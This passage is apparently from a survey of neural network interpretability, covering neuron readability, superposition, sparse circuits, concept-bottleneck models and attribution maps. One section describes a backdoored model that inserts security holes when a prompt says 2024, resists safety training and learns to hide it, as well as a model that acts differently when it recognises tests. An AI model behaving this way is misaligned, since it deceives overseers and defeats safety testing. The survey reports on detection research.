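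It is easy to find something two kinds of picture share, so a new description should also fit cases other than those that prompted it. The V-shape account does this to a modest extent, since it also fits flames and fireboats. But reinterpreting two examples from one classifier only removes evidence for superposition. Training produced superposition in the toy networks that Elhage and colleagues built, so Cammarata also needs evidence that real networks behave differently.

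### Retraining InceptionV1

Cammarata agrees that InceptionV1's deep layers were a mess and that almost none of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret. He thinks faults in the architecture made the later layers overflow, and weak tools made them look even worse. He retrained InceptionV1 on the same data and at the same size, using newer design improvements that help deep layers learn, and found 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer easy to interpret.

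If networks combine unrelated concepts in one neuron when they have too few neurons, smaller versions of a network should be harder to read. Cammarata trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found them broadly readable at every size. In a small version, one neuron covers many kinds of car, and in larger versions that neuron splits into several for specific cars.

Gao describes a harsher test, in which Cammarata cut one layer from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. Every signal had to pass through this layer. All ten neurons were still readable, but each covered a wider range of features. One neuron for curves and rings replaced ten detectors for curves at different angles, and two others each responded to some of the round shapes.

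These experiments are better evidence than the reinterpreted examples because Cammarata changed the amount of room and observed the effect. It is less clear how much the ten-neuron test counts against superposition. The theory predicts that features will share neurons only if they seldom occur together. Curves and circles may not be rare enough, since they appear in nearly every photograph, although most are absent at any given spot. The experiments with different sizes are more informative because the last layer represents rarer things, such as particular kinds of car.

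The improved InceptionV1 is also a different network from the one that puzzled researchers. When Cammarata retrains the original design, its deep layers are still messy. The result from the improved network shows that a classifier of this size can be readable, which is encouraging for newer designs that already include the improvements but less helpful for explaining older ones.

### Recursive generalization

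Many neurons do respond to things that look unrelated. Cammarata attributes most of these cases to what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron's existing uses give rise to new ones during training. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then came to detect "diy" and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Gao gives a visual example of a neuron that starts by responding to rapeseed flowers and spreads along several paths to yellow things, round things and dogs in flower fields, and eventually to broccoli.

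According to the superposition account, a network could have combined its features in many other ways that worked almost equally well, so a list of the things that activate a neuron is little help in understanding what it does. Cammarata argues that each feature is added to a neuron for a reason, and that someone who finds the path from one addition to the next can understand the neuron. He reports seeing this pattern wherever he has watched neurons grow during training, including in the hardest-to-read neurons of the original InceptionV1 design.

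A chain of associations can connect almost anything, so someone who knows only that a neuron responds to rapeseed and broccoli can invent a plausible path between them. Researchers could test a proposed chain on saved copies of the network from different stages of training. If the chain is right, the neuron should respond to "diy" before it responds to "do it yourself". Researchers could also ask people to find paths between randomly chosen pairs and see how often those people succeed.

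Some independent evidence suggests that the combinations are not arbitrary. In *Signal in the Noise*, Gong, Lai and colleagues found that language models with different architectures and training share polysemantic structure, which would be surprising if each model combined concepts at random. However, they describe the shared associations as stable but not fully intelligible, so their finding supports only half of Cammarata's claim.

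### Neuron poles and the 90% estimate

A neuron in a recent language model can have a strongly negative activation as well as a strongly positive one. The neurons described earlier compute max(0, z), which is never negative. Those in the Qwen and Llama models that these studies examine multiply two numbers instead:

activation = SiLU(g · x) × (u · x)

Here x is the token's current list of numbers, and g and u are the neuron's two lists of weights. The first factor is a gate because SiLU(z), which equals z / (1 + e⁻ᶻ), is close to z when z is large and positive and close to zero when z is large and negative.

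| g · x | u · x | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 5.7 |
| 3 | −2 | −5.7 |
| −3 | 2 | −0.3 |
| −3 | −2 | 0.3 |

The neuron then multiplies a fixed list of numbers, w, by its activation and adds the result to the residual stream. A strong negative activation therefore adds the opposite of what a strong positive one adds. A neuron pole is either the positive or the negative side of a neuron's activation. A neuron that responds to one thing at its positive pole and another at its negative pole looks mixed if researchers group the two together.

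In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, Cammarata and colleagues estimate that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. These estimates differ greatly from the 1.7% figure and from the result in Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), where the median neuron of a small model scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability.

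The estimate depends on how many of a neuron's weaker activations the audit includes. One neuron in the essay responds strongly to the Titanic and more weakly to other voyages and steam engines, which a reader could count as one function or several. Some apparent second functions came from the audit tool, which covered only the text before each activation and so missed that the neuron was often predicting the word "boat". When Cammarata looked more closely at strong activations, he put the share that were not arbitrary mixtures at about 97%, but the samples were small.

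There is also no agreed definition of what counts as one job. *NeuronScope* (2026), a method for explaining neurons with several AI agents, sorts the texts that activate a neuron into clusters and explains each cluster separately. It might divide one neuron into a cluster for causes and another for uses of prepositions, where a reader with a broader definition would see a single grammatical role. In a discussion of *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, a post on the Alignment Forum, one participant imagines a neuron that tracks entropy. An observer who had never heard of entropy would see the neuron respond to both warmth and the mixing of two gases, and would call it polysemantic.

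Cammarata discusses most of these problems himself. He included a number because early reviewers felt lost without one, and he thinks why things share a neuron matters much more than how many there are. This is reasonable, but it means the 90% figure is not strong evidence for his main claim. A better test would be to have people who don't know the hypothesis judge whether the things that activate a neuron belong together. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) promised in late November to publish a labelling study of the 90% figure.

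### Strong activations in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B

Goodfire's companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), relies less on whether a neuron's examples look alike. It examines Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. For each token, the researchers kept the strongest activations among the expert neurons that were running and set the other 92.2% to zero. The loss rose by only 2.9%. If the loss started at 2, that increase would lower the typical probability of the correct token from 13.5% to 12.8%.

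Someone explaining a particular token can ignore 92% of the neurons with little loss, but couldn't delete them from the model, because different neurons are strong for different tokens. According to inneratom-ai, 320 of 4,096 neurons remained in each layer, which still amounts to thousands of neurons for one token across the whole model.

The percentage also leaves out the model's shared expert, which runs for every token and which the ablation did not touch. When inneratom-ai counts the shared expert's neurons, the share that the model keeps rises from 7.8% to about 18%. Ranking all the neurons together lowers it to 12% for the same rise in loss. The model is still sparse by this measure, but somewhat less so than the 7.8% figure suggests.

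To find out what the strong activations do, Tigges and colleagues trace a small circuit each time a neuron is active, made up of the earlier neurons that drive the activation and the later ones it affects. The researchers then group similar circuits into "modes". A neuron that responds to Colorado, for example, also has a rare mode for tornadoes. Most neurons have either a single mode or one that accounts for the large majority of the neuron's effect.

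Grouping by circuit is better than grouping by topic, because two passages can look unrelated to a person and still play the same part in the computation. But someone still has to decide how similar two circuits must be to belong to the same mode. Even on the paper's account, some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

### Testing the written descriptions

AI agents then ran experiments on individual neurons and wrote a description of each. Tigges and colleagues checked the descriptions in several ways, including a detection test in which a language model read a description and judged whether the neuron would be active in a passage. The model was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.

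Comparing against random text makes the test easy. Few random passages mention Colorado, so even a loose description such as "American places" would do well. A harder test would use near misses, such as passages about Utah. The figure is also a poor guide to how useful a description would be for searching through ordinary text. Suppose that a neuron is active in one passage in 1,000, and that the judge correctly classifies 95% of the passages where it is active and 95% of those where it isn't. In 100,000 passages, the judge would correctly flag 95 and wrongly flag 4,995. Heap and colleagues also showed, with a similar test on sparse autoencoders, that descriptions can score well even when the network has random parameters.

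The simulation test is more demanding. The researchers switched off a neuron, which made the model's predictions worse. They then had a language model predict the neuron's activation at each token from the description alone, and put these predictions in the neuron's place. The score compares the improvement with the most that any replacement could achieve:

share recovered = damage repaired by the simulated activations / damage that can be repaired

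For strong activations, the descriptions recovered 73% of the restorable damage. This is much better evidence than the detection score, because a description has to get the activation strengths roughly right to recover the damage, and the result depends on what the model goes on to predict. But it covers only strong activations and the loss of one neuron. The errors might add up if someone replaced thousands of neurons with their descriptions.

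The researchers also used descriptions to write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. When this works, the description identifies something that activates the neuron, but the neuron may also respond to things the description omits.

### Circuits of a few hundred neurons

A neuron can have a clear description and still be a poor unit for explaining behaviour if each behaviour involves a large fraction of all the neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, tested this on Llama 3.1 8B, which has about 459,000 neurons. The model had to choose the right verb form to follow phrases such as "The athlete that the managers like", where the next word should be "does", not "do".

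The researchers first estimated how much each neuron contributed to the choice. They multiplied the change in its activation between the singular and the plural version of a sentence by the effect that a small change in that activation would have on the output, calculated on a simplified version of the model. They kept the neurons with the highest scores as the circuit and replaced every other neuron's activation with its average. If M is the full model's preference for the correct verb and E is its preference when every neuron has its average value, then

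faithfulness = (preference with only the circuit working − E) / (M − E)

completeness = (preference with only the circuit switched off − E) / (M − E)

A perfect circuit scores 1 for faithfulness and 0 for completeness, since nothing outside it should be able to do the task. A circuit of about 200 neurons came close to both scores, and the researchers needed roughly the same number of sparse autoencoder features to do this.

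Arora and colleagues found that earlier comparisons had made neurons look much worse than sparse autoencoders partly because researchers had often treated the MLP's output as its neurons. Each number in that output is a weighted sum over all the hidden neurons, and circuits built from these sums were about 100 times as large as circuits built from the hidden neurons themselves. The better scoring method closed the rest of the gap between neurons and sparse autoencoders.

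The verb sentences come from templates, like those in the study of "Mary" and "John". Circuits of MLP neurons also don't explain what the attention heads contribute, and a small circuit isn't necessarily readable. In a second task, though, the neurons could also be interpreted. The model had to name the capital of the state containing a given city, and small groups of neurons represented the state as an intermediate step. Changing these neurons changed the model's answer.

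### What a neuron adds to the output

Most of this work starts from what activates a neuron. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in an Anthropic study titled *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked instead at what each neuron contributes to the output. They describe a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that is active for two unrelated questions, one about a password-cracking program and one about the author of the fourth Gospel. The program is called John the Ripper, and in both cases the neuron makes "John" more likely. An automatic description of what activates the neuron did not mention the name. The gate is open only for the neuron's negative activations, so only those activations have any real effect on the output.

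Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. They also found that a neuron's output would mean roughly the same thing in most other layers. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but these generally represented concepts related to the fact. A fact can therefore be spread over many neurons and still be readable.

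The 1% figure does not measure the problem that made polysemantic neurons notorious, which is that they are active on unrelated subjects. The "John" neuron has this problem, so someone who used it to find passages about the Bible would also find passages about password cracking. Shone and Dunlap make a good case that this matters less for explaining an answer, because the neuron adds the same thing in both cases. It still matters as much as before for monitoring what a model is reading.

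### Few models, and names without explanations

These results come from a few models. The 90% estimate is for Qwen3-32B, the sparsity figure is for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and the verb circuits and the "John" neuron are from Llama 3.1 8B. Cammarata reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters, including Kimi K3, but inneratom-ai found that the share of neurons a model needs varies considerably between models. inneratom-ai also found that in two mixture-of-experts models, much of the apparent selectivity of expert neurons came from the router, which sends each expert tokens that are similar to one another. It had not yet checked this on the model Goodfire used.

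testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, points out that nobody outside the leading companies knows whether the methods work on their unpublished architectures, while expecting at least some to carry over. For open models, checking is getting easier. In November 2026 Neuronpedia's *The Residual Stream* announced that anyone could browse 8.6 million neurons from nine models on its website.

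Other critics accept that many neurons have sensible descriptions but doubt that these descriptions explain much. testingthewaters points out that researchers took up this work to explain harmful or unexpected behaviour and to anticipate it in future models. A list of what every neuron responds to does not explain why a model gave a customer dangerous advice. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that works on AI safety, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) reports Hilton's criticism, and adds that Chris Potts of Stanford called the essay little more than a hunch and that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found it interesting but not a significant change to the overall picture.

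Cammarata replied that some readers had taken his claims too far and that it remains open how much combinations of neurons matter. The circuits for verbs and state capitals partly answer the critics, since they explain how a model does something. There is also some evidence that readable neurons can be used in practice without training a separate tool. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap chose neurons by what activates them and what they add to the output. These neurons usually detected harmful text better than a keyword search but less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering models with them worked about as well as trained methods did, and they helped an auditor find behaviours that someone had hidden in a model by further training.

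### Where this view contradicts superposition

If superposition explains why one MLP neuron responds to several things, those things are unrelated and share the neuron because they rarely occur together. If Cammarata is right, they are related, at least through a chain of steps. Superposition predicts that when a network loses neurons, rare, unrelated features will crowd into those that remain, whereas Cammarata expects each remaining neuron to cover a broader concept.

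Neurons can be polysemantic without superposition, which is when a network stores more features than it has neurons. Finding polysemantic neurons is therefore not enough to show superposition. Suppose two neurons store "cat" as (0.7, 0.7) and "car" as (0.7, −0.7). Each neuron responds to both features, so both neurons are polysemantic. But the network stores only two features in two neurons, in perpendicular directions, so there is no superposition.

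Both views could be right about different parts of a language model. GPT-3 has about 4.7 million MLP neurons, and each adds its own direction to a residual stream of only 12,288 numbers. At most 12,288 directions can be perpendicular to one another, and there are 384 neurons for each. Unless hundreds of neurons write the same thing, their outputs must overlap, even if each neuron is clear by itself. Linsefors (2026) defends this combination in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*. She argues that there is much more need for compression in the residual stream than in the MLP neurons, and that superposition everywhere would cause too much interference for the network to work well.

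If so, sparse autoencoders can be useful even if Cammarata is right about neurons. Templeton and colleagues trained theirs on the residual stream of Claude 3 Sonnet, where Linsefors would expect features to overlap. Attention heads also read from the residual stream, so finding out what information a head moves from one word to another may still require separating overlapping directions, even if every neuron in the model has a clear description.

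## The view that one should test behaviour or build simpler models instead

Researchers use dictionaries of features and descriptions of neurons to try to explain a large network after training. Some researchers think a full explanation of this kind is the wrong goal. They doubt that there is one short enough for a person to use, and would test the network to decide whether to trust it. Others would replace the network, at least for important decisions, with a model that people can follow from the start.

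### Why a short explanation may not exist

In the AI Frontiers article *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) argue that large networks are complex systems, like the weather or the human mind, in which huge numbers of parts affect one another weakly. Drivers often can't say why they picked one parking space over the next, because the choice came from many small influences they never noticed. Hendrycks and Hiscott see no reason to assume that a network reasons in steps a person could grasp.

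They also argue that a short explanation of a large model has to leave something out. The parameters of a leading model fill terabytes, while a paragraph takes up about a kilobyte, a billion times less. If a paragraph captured what the model does, engineers could probably build a far smaller model that did the same thing. Hendrycks and Hiscott expect a short explanation to omit the unusual cases that no simple rule covers, which are often the cases in which a system does harm.

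This is a good argument against explaining a whole model in a paragraph, but it doesn't rule out short explanations of particular behaviours. A paragraph can explain how a telephone directory is arranged, even though it can't include all the numbers. The circuit for "Mary" and "John" in GPT-2 small covers very little of that model, but researchers used it to predict which sentences would cause errors.

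Hendrycks and Hiscott also point to the field's record. In 2021, researchers found a neuron in BERT that seemed to respond to one kind of sentence, but on a different dataset it responded most strongly to other kinds. In March 2025, Google DeepMind gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority, partly because they did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages. Hendrycks and Hiscott call the returns on a decade of work "roughly nonexistent". Their verdict now looks too harsh, because the 2026 studies have since found small, readable circuits of neurons.

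They would still look inside networks, but at a higher level. They recommend representation engineering, which studies patterns of activity across many neurons and strengthens or weakens the patterns that go with a trait such as honesty. This doesn't require knowing what each neuron does.

### Aspirin, lithium and the limits of testing

The philosopher Alex John London argued for trusting tested but unexplained systems in a 2019 article on AI in medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin and lithium because they worked, though nobody knew how aspirin relieves pain for nearly a century and it is still uncertain why lithium stabilises mood. London argues that medical theories about causes are often incomplete or wrong, so careful measurement of results can be a better guide than an explanation. Insisting on software that doctors can understand could deprive patients of more accurate diagnoses. He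 would instead require evidence that a system is accurate at a specific task, and would limit its use to that task.

The main objection to testing is that it covers only the situations somebody tried. Suppose a model fails with probability p on each request. The chance that it passes n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is 5% when p is about 3/n. A model that passes all of 3,000 tests could still fail once in 1,000 requests, or 1,000 times a day if it answers a million. This calculation also assumes that the tests resemble later use. The pneumonia network, for example, did well on new X-rays from its own hospitals despite its shortcut.

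London's proposal deals with part of this objection. A regulator who had seen results from only two hospitals would approve the network for only those two, and anyone who wanted to use it in Indiana would have to test it there. The proposal is harder to apply to a general language model, because people ask it about almost anything.

The comparison with drugs is also limited because a language model, unlike aspirin, may act differently in a trial than outside one. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security holes when it gave 2024. Tests that used only 2023 prompts would have missed the problem. Standard safety training failed to remove the 2024 behaviour, and training on adversarial prompts often made the model better at hiding it.

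In a follow-up study, simple classifiers detected from the model's activations whether the hidden behaviour had been triggered, with an AUC above 0.99. So the activations contained evidence that the outputs did not show until the behaviour occurred. But the researchers had planted the behaviour themselves and knew there was something to detect, which an auditor of an ordinary model would not know.

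Barez and colleagues argue that internal evidence is needed most when a model may be hiding its aims, when a guarantee has to hold beyond the tested inputs, or when someone wants to show that a model lacks a dangerous ability. A test can show that a model has an ability, but if the ability doesn't appear, the tester may just have used the wrong prompt.

Defenders of testing can reply that internal analysis has the same gap. Barez and colleagues themselves describe a hypothetical team that examines 30% of a model's computation and finds no circuit for deception, although one could be in the other 70%. Showing that an ability is absent would take a nearly complete account of the model, which nobody has. They also report that AI agents auditing other models with current tools for internal analysis have no clear advantage over agents that only send prompts and read the answers. For now, the case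 for internal evidence rests more on what tests cannot do in principle than on cases where internal analysis found something tests had missed.

### Using partial understanding where it helps

Neel Nanda and colleagues (2025) take a middle position, which Barez and colleagues call pragmatic interpretability. Nanda's group doesn't think researchers need a full account of a model to make it safer. They would choose tasks that researchers can study on current models and that resemble the problems they expect in more powerful ones, then use whatever method works best, even if it doesn't involve looking inside the model.

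Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, behaved differently when it recognised that it was being tested. Researchers found a direction in its activations associated with this recognition and suppressed that direction during safety tests. They could then see how the model behaved when it was less aware of being tested, although they had not worked out how it recognised tests. In another study, researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked several teams to find out what was wrong with it. Because the researchers knew the answer, they could compare the teams' methods fairly.

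Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, defends the more ambitious aim of understanding models completely. Supporters of that aim argue that partial understanding cannot rule out a hidden failure. Testing cannot rule one out either, and a partial method can still find failures that would otherwise reach users. The pragmatic programme also has an advantage over much earlier work, because its tasks show whether a method beats simpler alternatives.

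### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin criticises keeping a black box and adding a second, simpler model to explain it. If the simpler model always matched the black box, nobody would need the black box. If it matches 90% of the time, it is wrong about one case in ten, and a person whose loan or parole depends on the decision can't tell whether theirs is one of those cases.

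The two-neuron network from the beginning illustrates Rudin's argument. "The distance between the two inputs" describes every output correctly, so anyone with that description can calculate the distance directly and discard the network. The argument is weaker against explanations that aren't meant to replace the model. Someone who learns that a pneumonia network relies on hospital identity can't reproduce its outputs from that fact, but has good reason to stop using the network.

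Rudin also disputes that simpler models are less accurate. One of the paper's examples is COMPAS, a secret commercial program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. A list of three rules based on age, sex and earlier offences predicted new arrests about as well. Many models often fit the same data equally well, and Rudin thinks at least one of them will often be simple. This is most plausible when the inputs are meaningful on their own, such as age or number of arrests. A single pixel means almost nothing, so an interpretable image classifier has to construct meaningful quantities first.

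### A classifier that goes through named concepts

A concept bottleneck model, which Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020, does this in two steps. A neural network first looks at the picture and gives a score to each of a list of concepts that people have chosen. A linear model then works out the label from those scores alone. Suppose the task is to tell woodpeckers from cardinals using three concepts:

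| Concept | Score for this picture | Weight for "woodpecker" | Weight for "cardinal" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chisel-shaped beak | 0.9 | 4 | −2 |
| Black-and-white back | 0.3 | 1 | 0 |
| Red body | 0.6 | −1 | 3 |

The total for "woodpecker" is 0.9 × 4 + 0.3 × 1 − 0.6 × 1 = 3.3, and the total for "cardinal" is −1.8 + 0 + 1.8 = 0. The model answers "woodpecker", mainly because of the beak. If a birdwatcher sees that a shadow has distorted the beak and changes its score to 0, the totals become −0.3 and 1.8, and the answer changes to "cardinal". Few explanations of an ordinary classifier let a user correct a mistake this directly.

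People have to label each training picture with its concepts as well as its species. Training reduces two losses, one for the concepts and one for the final label. If the list of concepts omits something important, such as size, the model is less accurate. Barez and colleagues note that newer versions recover accuracy by passing extra information alongside the concepts, but users can't read that information.

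The first step of a concept bottleneck model, which scores concepts such as beak shape, is still an ordinary neural network. If most woodpeckers in the training pictures cling to tree trunks, it may learn to report a chisel-shaped beak whenever it detects bark. The linear step would still be clear, but the explanation would be misleading. A concept bottleneck can therefore move a shortcut from predicting the label to predicting a concept. The concept scores do let testers check for this, since they can compare the beak score with the beak in the picture.

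Prototype models use examples instead of named concepts. Rudin and colleagues built a bird classifier that compares patches of a new picture with patches from its training pictures. It multiplies each similarity score by a weight and adds up the results for each species. A user can see which training photograph the network matched to the bird's head, but not whether the match was based on colour, shape or something else.

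### Steerling-8B and its concept module

In August 2026 the company Guide Labs applied the concept bottleneck to a language model. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes Steerling-8B, which has 8 billion parameters and was trained on 1.35 trillion tokens. It is a transformer, but it generates text by filling in blocks of 64 hidden tokens instead of always predicting the next token.

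No list of concepts existed for such a wide range of text, so the company made one. A language model tagged 44 million short passages, and software grouped the tags into 33,732 concepts. Another network then labelled the training text with them. In a small trial, people rated from 1 to 5 how well different names fitted the words typical of a concept. The automatic names averaged 3.98, and names written by people averaged 3.50.

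The concept module comes after the last layer. Before the model turns its final list of numbers, h, into token scores, the module splits h into three parts:

h = k + u + ε

Each named concept has a direction, and k is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by how active the concept is. The part u is a similar sum over 101,196 concepts that have no names in advance and that the model forms during training. Whatever remains is ε. If w is the list of weights for a particular token, the token's score splits in the same way:

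score = k · w + u · w + ε · w

If a concept for publishing is active at 0.8, and the product of its direction with the weights for "paperback" is 2.5, the concept adds 2 to the score for "paperback". The finished model uses at most 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts for each token, so a person can go through them all.

Madsen and colleagues stress that this breakdown is exact, but it would be exact for any choice of concepts, because ε is defined as whatever the concepts leave over. The share of the score that the concepts account for matters more. Before the final training on instructions, the named and unnamed concepts together made up 87.6% of the combined size of the three terms, but that figure doesn't separate the named concepts from the unnamed ones.

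The module also explains only the last step. It shows which concepts raised the score for "paperback", but not why the 32 earlier layers activated those concepts. Madsen and colleagues say they don't claim the whole model is understandable. They also warn that a concept may contain more than its name suggests, as when "sports" carries hidden information about gender.

### What the concept module costs

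Madsen and colleagues measured how much the module worsens performance by training smaller models with and without it and comparing how quickly the loss fell as they used more computing power. They describe the difference as a small, fixed offset. For models of Steerling's type, the best loss was proportional to C^−0.053 without the module and C^−0.072 with it, where C is the amount of computation. Taken literally, this means that models with the module improve faster. They attribute this to a handicap in their smallest models, where the module made up about 89% of the parameters.

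The comparison shows no sign of a penalty that grows with size, but its largest run used only about 1/250 of the computation that went into Steerling-8B, so it doesn't measure the penalty at 8 billion parameters. The full model's loss was 2.72, which is 0.11 higher than the researchers had forecast from the small models, but that difference is the error in their forecast rather than the penalty from the module.

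The model clearly performed worse when everything was forced through the concepts. When the researchers removed ε from a smaller model, its loss ended well above that of the version with ε. Its accuracy on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of how a passage continues, levelled off at about 31%, compared with 36% with ε and 25% for guessing. They therefore kept ε, even though it is the part that no concept explains.

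Comparisons with other models are less informative about the module. Steerling-8B averaged 51.6% on seven tests before instruction training, against 57.8% for six open models of similar size. After that training, it averaged 33.6% on six tests, against 45.4% for five such models. The other models were trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation, and Steerling-8B was trained on little mathematics and code, so the module may account for only a small part of the gap.

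GPT-3 has 22 times as many parameters as Steerling-8B, and Mistral Large 4 has 125 times as many. The module would be easy to fit into a larger model, since it takes up 4% of the parameters at Steerling's size and would take up less than 1% in the largest models. Nobody has yet shown how much accuracy a larger model with the module would lose, or whether its concepts would still be useful for harder tasks.

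### Transformers with few connections

Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI have tried to simplify the kind of layers that Steerling-8B leaves unexplained. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), they trained transformers while forcing most of the weights to be zero. A zero weight removes a connection, so each neuron depends on only a few others.

The researchers then looked for the smallest circuit that could carry out each of several simple tasks. On average, these circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with a similar loss. Switching off a circuit while leaving the rest of the network intact severely damaged performance, which shows that the circuit was necessary.

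*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) extends this work to single weights and reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in such models have an understandable role, far more than in ordinary models. Nobody has to choose the concepts beforehand, so researchers may discover something they didn't expect. Barez and colleagues consider this an advantage over concept bottlenecks for safety, where the most worrying failures may be ones nobody thought to list. But people still have to work out what each part does.

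These models are much further in size from the largest ones than Steerling-8B is. Gao and colleagues found it hard to keep them readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters, whereas Mistral Large 4 has a trillion parameters. One possible solution is to train a sparse model alongside an existing ordinary one, with "bridges" that translate the activations of each into those of the other. Researchers could then study a behaviour in the sparse model and use the bridges to check whether the ordinary model produces it in the same way. Without that check, Rudin's objection would apply again, because the sparse model would be standing in for the ordinary one, and its explanation would be wrong wherever the two differed.

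## Can explanation tools find a shortcut that nobody suspected?

Researchers disagree about whether explanation tools can reveal shortcuts that nobody suspected. A network that recognises cows by the grass, for example, does well on ordinary tests, so those tests don't expose the fault. If existing tools can reveal such shortcuts, the opacity of image classifiers is a practical problem that better tools can solve, and there is less reason to replace the classifiers with simpler models. If the tools only confirm what people already suspect, the problem remains, because an engineer who suspects the grass can test for it without a tool, for instance by photographing cows on sand.

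### How attribution maps and LIME work

To mark the parts of a picture that most affected its label, the simplest attribution maps use the gradient. The computer works out how the score S for a label would change if the brightness xᵢ of each pixel changed slightly, much as it does for the loss and the parameters during training:

map value at pixel i = ∂S / ∂xᵢ

If raising a pixel's brightness by 0.01 raises the score for "horse" by 0.03, the gradient at that pixel is 3. A gradient describes only the effect of small changes, so it may be close to zero for a cue so strong that weakening it slightly barely changes the score.

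Another method, occlusion, covers one part of the photograph at a time and measures how far the score falls. Suppose a classifier with two labels scores a photograph 4 for "horse" and 2 for "car". Softmax turns these scores into a probability of 88% for "horse".

| Part covered | Score for "horse" | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| Horse's head | 3.6 | 0.4 |
| Rider | 3.8 | 0.2 |
| Fence | 3.3 | 0.7 |
| Corner with a copyright tag | 1.0 | 3.0 |

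The map would mark the corner most strongly. If the score for "car" stays at 2, covering the tag lowers the probability of "horse" to 27%, and the classifier labels the image "car".

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which hides many parts at once. It divides the picture into patches of similar pixels, greys out random combinations of them and records the classifier's output f each time. It then fits a linear model to the results:

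g = c + w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + …

Here zᵢ is 1 if patch i is visible and 0 if it is grey. LIME chooses the weights that minimize the sum of π × (f − g)² over all samples, where π is larger for samples that resemble the original picture. It also limits how many patches get a weight, so a person can read the result. The linear model describes the classifier only for variations of this one picture.

The table shows two classifiers and a picture with just two patches, a horse and a tag.

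| Visible patches | Classifier 1, probability of "horse" | Classifier 2, probability of "horse" |
|---|---|---|
| Horse and tag | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Tag only | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Horse only | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Neither | 0.2 | 0.1 |

For classifier 1, a constant of 0.2 and weights of 0.1 for the horse and 0.6 for the tag fit every row exactly. For classifier 2, either the horse or the tag is enough. Covering one patch at a time never lowers its output, so an occlusion map would make both patches look unimportant. If all four samples count equally, LIME gives each patch a weight of 0.4. That is closer to the truth, but the linear model then predicts an impossible probability of 1.1 for the whole picture, because no weighted sum can express "either is enough".

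### A tag on horses and a border around aeroplanes

The best-known success of attribution maps involves photographs of horses. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs. One was a neural network, and the other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that summarises small local patterns and passes the summary to a linear model. Their test scores for horses were almost the same, with an average precision of 81.6% for the network and 80.5% for the Fisher vector classifier.

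The researchers made each map by working backwards from the final score, dividing it among the parts of each earlier stage until every pixel had a share. The shares added up to the score. The neural network's maps marked the horse and rider. The Fisher vector classifier's maps mostly marked the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse photographs had a copyright tag. When the researchers edited the tag out of a photograph, this classifier no longer recognised the horse. When they added the tag to a picture of a Ferrari, its answer changed from "car" to "horse". Removing the tag hardly affected the neural network.

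The faulty classifier in this example was therefore not a neural network, but the tool did find a cue that nobody was looking for. Lapuschkin and colleagues report that the tags had gone unnoticed for almost a decade.

They also found a shortcut in the neural network, using a program that groups the maps for a whole class by similarity so that a person can inspect the groups. One group of aeroplane maps marked the edges of the picture. The network accepted only square pictures, so the researchers had filled out the others by repeating the pixels at the border. Around aeroplanes, this filling was usually plain blue sky, and the network had learned to use it. Changing how the pictures were filled out strongly affected the network's output.

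This is the clearest case in which a tool exposed an unsuspected shortcut in a neural network, and it shows that such tools can do more than confirm suspicions. It doesn't show how often they succeed, because nobody knows which other cues the network used. The maps alone weren't enough, since the researchers had already inspected maps for all 20 classes by hand and missed the border.

### Markers and shoulders in COVID X-rays

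With medical images, researchers have more often started from a suspicion. Early in the pandemic, several groups trained networks to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays, taking positive X-rays from one source and negative ones from another. A network could then use any difference between the sources to predict the label. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained networks this way on 408 positive X-rays, from scientific publications and websites, and 112,120 negative ones, from the National Institutes of Health. The networks lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from hospitals in Spain.

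Attribution maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they often highlighted the letters that technicians place on an X-ray to distinguish left from right. To test whether these letters affected the prediction, DeGrave and colleagues swapped them between a positive and a negative X-ray. The predicted log-odds of COVID-19 (the logarithm of the probability of disease divided by the probability of no disease) fell by 5.63 for the positive X-ray and rose by 13.85 for the negative one. The rise multiplied the odds by about a million.

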